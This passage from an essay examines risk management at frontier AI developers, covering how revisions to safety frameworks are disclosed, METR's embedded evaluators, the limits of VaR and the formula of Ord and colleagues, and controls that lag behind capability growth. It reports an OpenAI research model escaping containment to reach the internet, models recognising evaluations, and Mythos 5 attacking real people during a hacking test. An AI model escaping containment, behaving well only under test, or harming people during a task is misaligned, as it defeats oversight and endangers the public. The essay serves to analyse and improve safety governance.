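Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered how a commitment bound the developer, for instance by moving a threshold or turning "must" into "may". For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

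Developers had published accounts of the revisions for eight of the pairs, which together contained 392 material changes. On the strict standard, developers failed to identify 252 of these changes, or 64 percent. The 252 include 134 changes where the developer mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without making clear what had happened to it. The lenient standard counts those 134 as disclosed, which lowers the share to 30 percent. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the numerical example, "2x", and the 2020 to 2024 baseline from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

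Zhu also found that 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to just under half when the 173 new commitments are included. Developers were more open about strengthenings, failing to identify 52 percent of them on the strict standard, compared with 70 percent of weakenings.

The 64 percent figure is less exact than it looks. It leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. If Zhu counts changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict figure drops to 49 percent. A version of Claude, made by one of the twelve developers, did the first round of coding. Zhu, who designed the measure, reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. No other person coded the data,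 and the later checks also used Claude models. Two of these models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, but on the same fifty cases their strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58. A different coder would probably reach the same broad finding, but another person ought to test this.

A more basic limit is that documents do not show what a developer actually does. A developer can delete a promise and still do what it promised, or keep it in writing and ignore it, much as Equifax had policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Zhu makes no claim about motives, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures they introduced.

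European and Californian rules require developers to explain their revisions but not to list every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring that list as well. Power might object to another document, but this one would be difficult to fake because anyone could check it against the old and new versions.

Even full disclosure would not stop a developer from weakening its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic openly loosened its unilateral commitments to pause and explained its reasons at length. The same revision contained 86 material changes, and Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not identify 58 of them on the strict standard and 27 on the lenient one. One change Anthropic did not mention was dropping a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers could learn of the most important change from Anthropic, but they had to compare the two versions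 themselves to find many of the others.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Someone who works inside a company can see its practices as well as its documents. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

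METR had been working with Anthropic's internal data since August. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Even a careful reader of the public report could not have discovered how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

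METR also offered the kind of fallible expert judgement that Power wants more of, and that a box-ticking exercise would not have produced. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

But the public has to take much of this assessment on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than the one it described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic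 co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement as long as METR stays independent.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR therefore has a secondary risk of its own, since a harsh report might lead Anthropic not to invite it back. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but examiners have legal authority. Anthropic has said it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

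## Rare, unforeseen and fast-moving AI risks

Independent evaluators such as METR can check whether a developer follows its own risk process, but that process may still be unsuited to AI. ERM took shape around risks such as fraud, bad loans and lawsuits. A company encounters these often, bears most of the losses itself and usually has time to adjust its controls from one year to the next. The worst harms from AI might be very rare or entirely new, fall mostly on people outside the company, and become possible between two annual reviews. These differences weaken the analogy with ordinary business risk, though in some respects less than critics think.

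### What value at risk leaves out

VaR, the measure that reassured UBS, always specifies a period and a confidence level. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99 percent, the bank expects to lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. VaR doesn't show how much the bank could lose on the hundredth day, so a portfolio that would lose $11 million that day can have the same VaR as one that would lose $5 billion.

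The 99 percent is also only as reliable as the statistical assumptions behind it. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained a 27 percent loss since January at one of the bank's main hedge funds by saying that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far daily results typically stray from their average. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if results followed the bell curve, or normal distribution. A loss of 2 standard deviations would occur about once in 44 trading days, and a loss of 5 about once in 14,000 years. A loss of 25 would occur roughly once in 10^135 years, so even one such day would be overwhelming evidence that the bell curve was the wrong model.

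Goldman's defenders could answer that real losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme results are much more common than the bell curve implies. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this too quickly in a footnote, arguing that the event would still be practically impossible even if its true probability were 10^100 times higher. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 300 years. Several in one week would still be hard to explain, but the expected wait for one depends almost entirely on which distribution the analyst picked.

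*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes a similar point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners blamed its 1998 collapse on a "10 sigma" event. Under the bell curve, the chance of such an event is about 1 in 10^23. By Bayes' rule, anyone who had given a fat-tailed curve even a one-in-a-million chance of being right should have switched to it after the loss.

The scoring that many companies use under ERM is cruder than VaR. Suppose the company with the ransomware risk also considers whether its model could help someone start a pandemic. Its staff give this the lowest likelihood, 1, and the highest impact, 5. The score is 5, well below the board's limit of 8, so the pandemic ranks below the ransomware. On this scale, a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance can both be a 1, and a billion-dollar loss and the deaths of millions can both be a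 5.

A defender of ERM could fix the scale without giving up ERM, for instance by setting a separate limit for risks of mass death. Whether AI catastrophe belongs in the far tail is also disputed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials behind their warnings, and argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities people put on an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those estimates are right, VaR's failure to measure extreme losses matters less. A company doesn't need a theory of fat tails to see that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is too high, but it does need someone to estimate that probability and record it.

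### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out with a short formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose a developer puts this at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. The overall risk is therefore about one in a thousand, a thousand times the stated figure.

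A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. An analysis can also be wrong because its theory is false or because the analyst applied a good theory through a bad model.

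The 10 percent is much harder to defend, since nobody knows how dangerous a release would be if the analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values will rarely be available. But even if the figure were one in a thousand, the total would be about one in 91,000, eleven times what the developer stated. A company should not report a risk of one in a million unless it can be 99.9999 percent sure of its reasoning.

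Allowing for error mostly raises a risk estimate that is close to zero, even if errors in either direction are equally likely, because the true risk could be much higher than stated but only slightly lower. It has little effect on larger estimates, such as a stated risk of 10 percent.

More checking helps if the checks are independent. If two analyses each have a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed in only one case in 10,000. The three lines model could in principle provide the second analysis. At UBS, however, the desk's hedges and the bank's VaR both relied on past prices, so they failed together.

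Financial statisticians can also set an upper limit on the probability of a large loss when several models compete. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) does this and tests the method on 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index, but a frontier AI developer doesn't have that many comparable releases to learn from.

### Risks that nobody has listed

All these calculations assume that someone has thought of X. An unknown unknown, an event that nobody has listed in the risk register, has no owner, score or control.

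*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Most developers scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking.

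Most of the companies had barely tried ERM, so these scores don't show that it failed. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. The frameworks may also understate what developers do, since Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments rather than practice. They took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers, so the low scores partly measure how much the companies' frameworks differ from the assessors' own proposal. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several developers have since revised their frameworks.

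Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. ERM has most to offer on governance, where developers can borrow risk officers, committees and auditors from other industries. No other industry has needed a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, so developers have none to borrow.

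In their review, Ziosi and colleagues distinguish open problems that persist because companies have not adopted practices experts already agree on from those that persist because there is no stable scientific consensus on what works. A stricter ERM programme could help with the first kind. With the second, a diligent risk officer looking for a well-tested safeguard would often find little evidence. They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although ERM plainly asks for this.

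In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to add to the list. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group. A team of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The teams work independently so that the writers don't assess their own scenarios, and both teams repeat the exercise as technology changes.

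Carpenter and colleagues cite as a precedent a US government programme that asks insurers to price imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest, and insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. An underwriter who knows which buildings are downwind can do this fairly well. But in the instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the government asks insurers only how much they would lose, not how likely the attack is. For AI, underwriters would have to estimate the likelihood too, with no past cases to check their estimates against.

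Even so, a company could add this exercise to an ERM programme at modest cost, and it would probably turn up risks that a questionnaire would miss. It might also calm some fears, since a vague worry can look less plausible once someone spells out each step. The exercise can't remove the deepest uncertainty, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, because no team can tell how many events it has failed to imagine.

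### Harm that falls on other people

A company could list a risk, estimate it correctly and still do too little about it, because ERM exists to protect the organisation's objectives and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

A hypothetical developer is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm to the world is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If the disaster bankrupts the company, the owners lose $500 billion, so their expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely would prevent expected harm worth five times its cost. But it would cost the owners at least four times what it saved them, so a board that manages risk competently on their behalf would turn it down.

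This calculation is crude, because a disaster on that scale might also harm directors in ways their shareholdings do not capture. Banks have a similar problem, which is one reason governments regulate them. ERM also allows a company to make public safety one of its objectives and score impact accordingly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does roughly this. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, whoever suffers the harm.

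That answers the objection about definitions, but it doesn't change who pays for the safeguard. Even if a company counts outside harm in its risk register, its owners in this example bear only a twentieth of the expected loss, and its competitors may not count that harm at all. Current fines are too small to make up the difference. As Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, which is 0.0002 percent of the value of a $500 billion company. Insurance doesn't solve the problem either unless the law makes the developer liable and requires it to carry cover for far more than the company is worth.

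### Controls that fall behind

METR's measurements suggest how far an annual risk review can fall behind. They estimate the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. If a review in January covers a model that can do three-hour tasks, the next January's review will cover one that can do thirty-hour tasks.

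The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths are much less certain, and one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A tenfold increase in task length does not mean a tenfold increase in danger, but a filter tested last January was tested against a much weaker model.

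ERM allows companies to review risks more than once a year. Under its framework, OpenAI reassesses the framework itself at least every twelve months, decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and acts sooner after a serious incident. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would still roughly triple in six months, so timely reviews depend mostly on the incident trigger.

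OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI had just had a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. It tightened restrictions on internet access for higher-risk work and expanded its automatic monitoring, which now used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing safety framework.

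About a month later, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering around a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a stricter arrangement in which frontier training has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment for gaps, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

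The company deserves some credit for stopping valuable work within days, which UBS never did with its CDO desk, and for introducing controls specific enough to test. But both rounds of changes followed an incident, and the August controls did not prevent the September escape. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Aviation and nuclear power also became safer by learning from accidents, but they could survive each one. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible, in which case improving the controls afterwards would be too late.

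OpenAI has also begun to move towards safety cases, which come from safety-critical engineering, not COSO. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case shifts the burden of proof, because a release must wait until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe, whereas under a risk register it goes ahead unless somebody enters a risk that scores too high. Gaps in the company's knowledge therefore count against the release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.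 Because a safety case is an argument, the warning from Ord and colleagues about hidden flaws also applies to it in full.

### Models that suspect a test

Risk registers and safety cases both depend on tests of the safeguards. An AI model, unlike a fire door, might behave better because an auditor is testing it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

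The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how often a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. In the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure measures suspicion, not changes in behaviour. A model that behaves well while suspecting a test may behave just as well in real use, but the test can't show whether it will.

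Auditors face a similar problem, since traders and managers also behave better during an inspection. Auditors respond by making surprise visits and examining records of ordinary work. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in actual use, often by having one model read another's actions and written reasoning. However, AISI's testing indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

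Repeating evaluations also gives a developer less evidence if the model recognises them as tests. If a model behaves well in ten evaluations but recognised all ten as tests, the results could all be misleading for the same reason. The earlier calculation, in which two independent analyses were much better than one, then no longer applies.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend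 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model seems to think nothing is real. A developer that followed this advice could still use a failed test to stop a release, but would need evidence from outside the test to justify going ahead after a pass.
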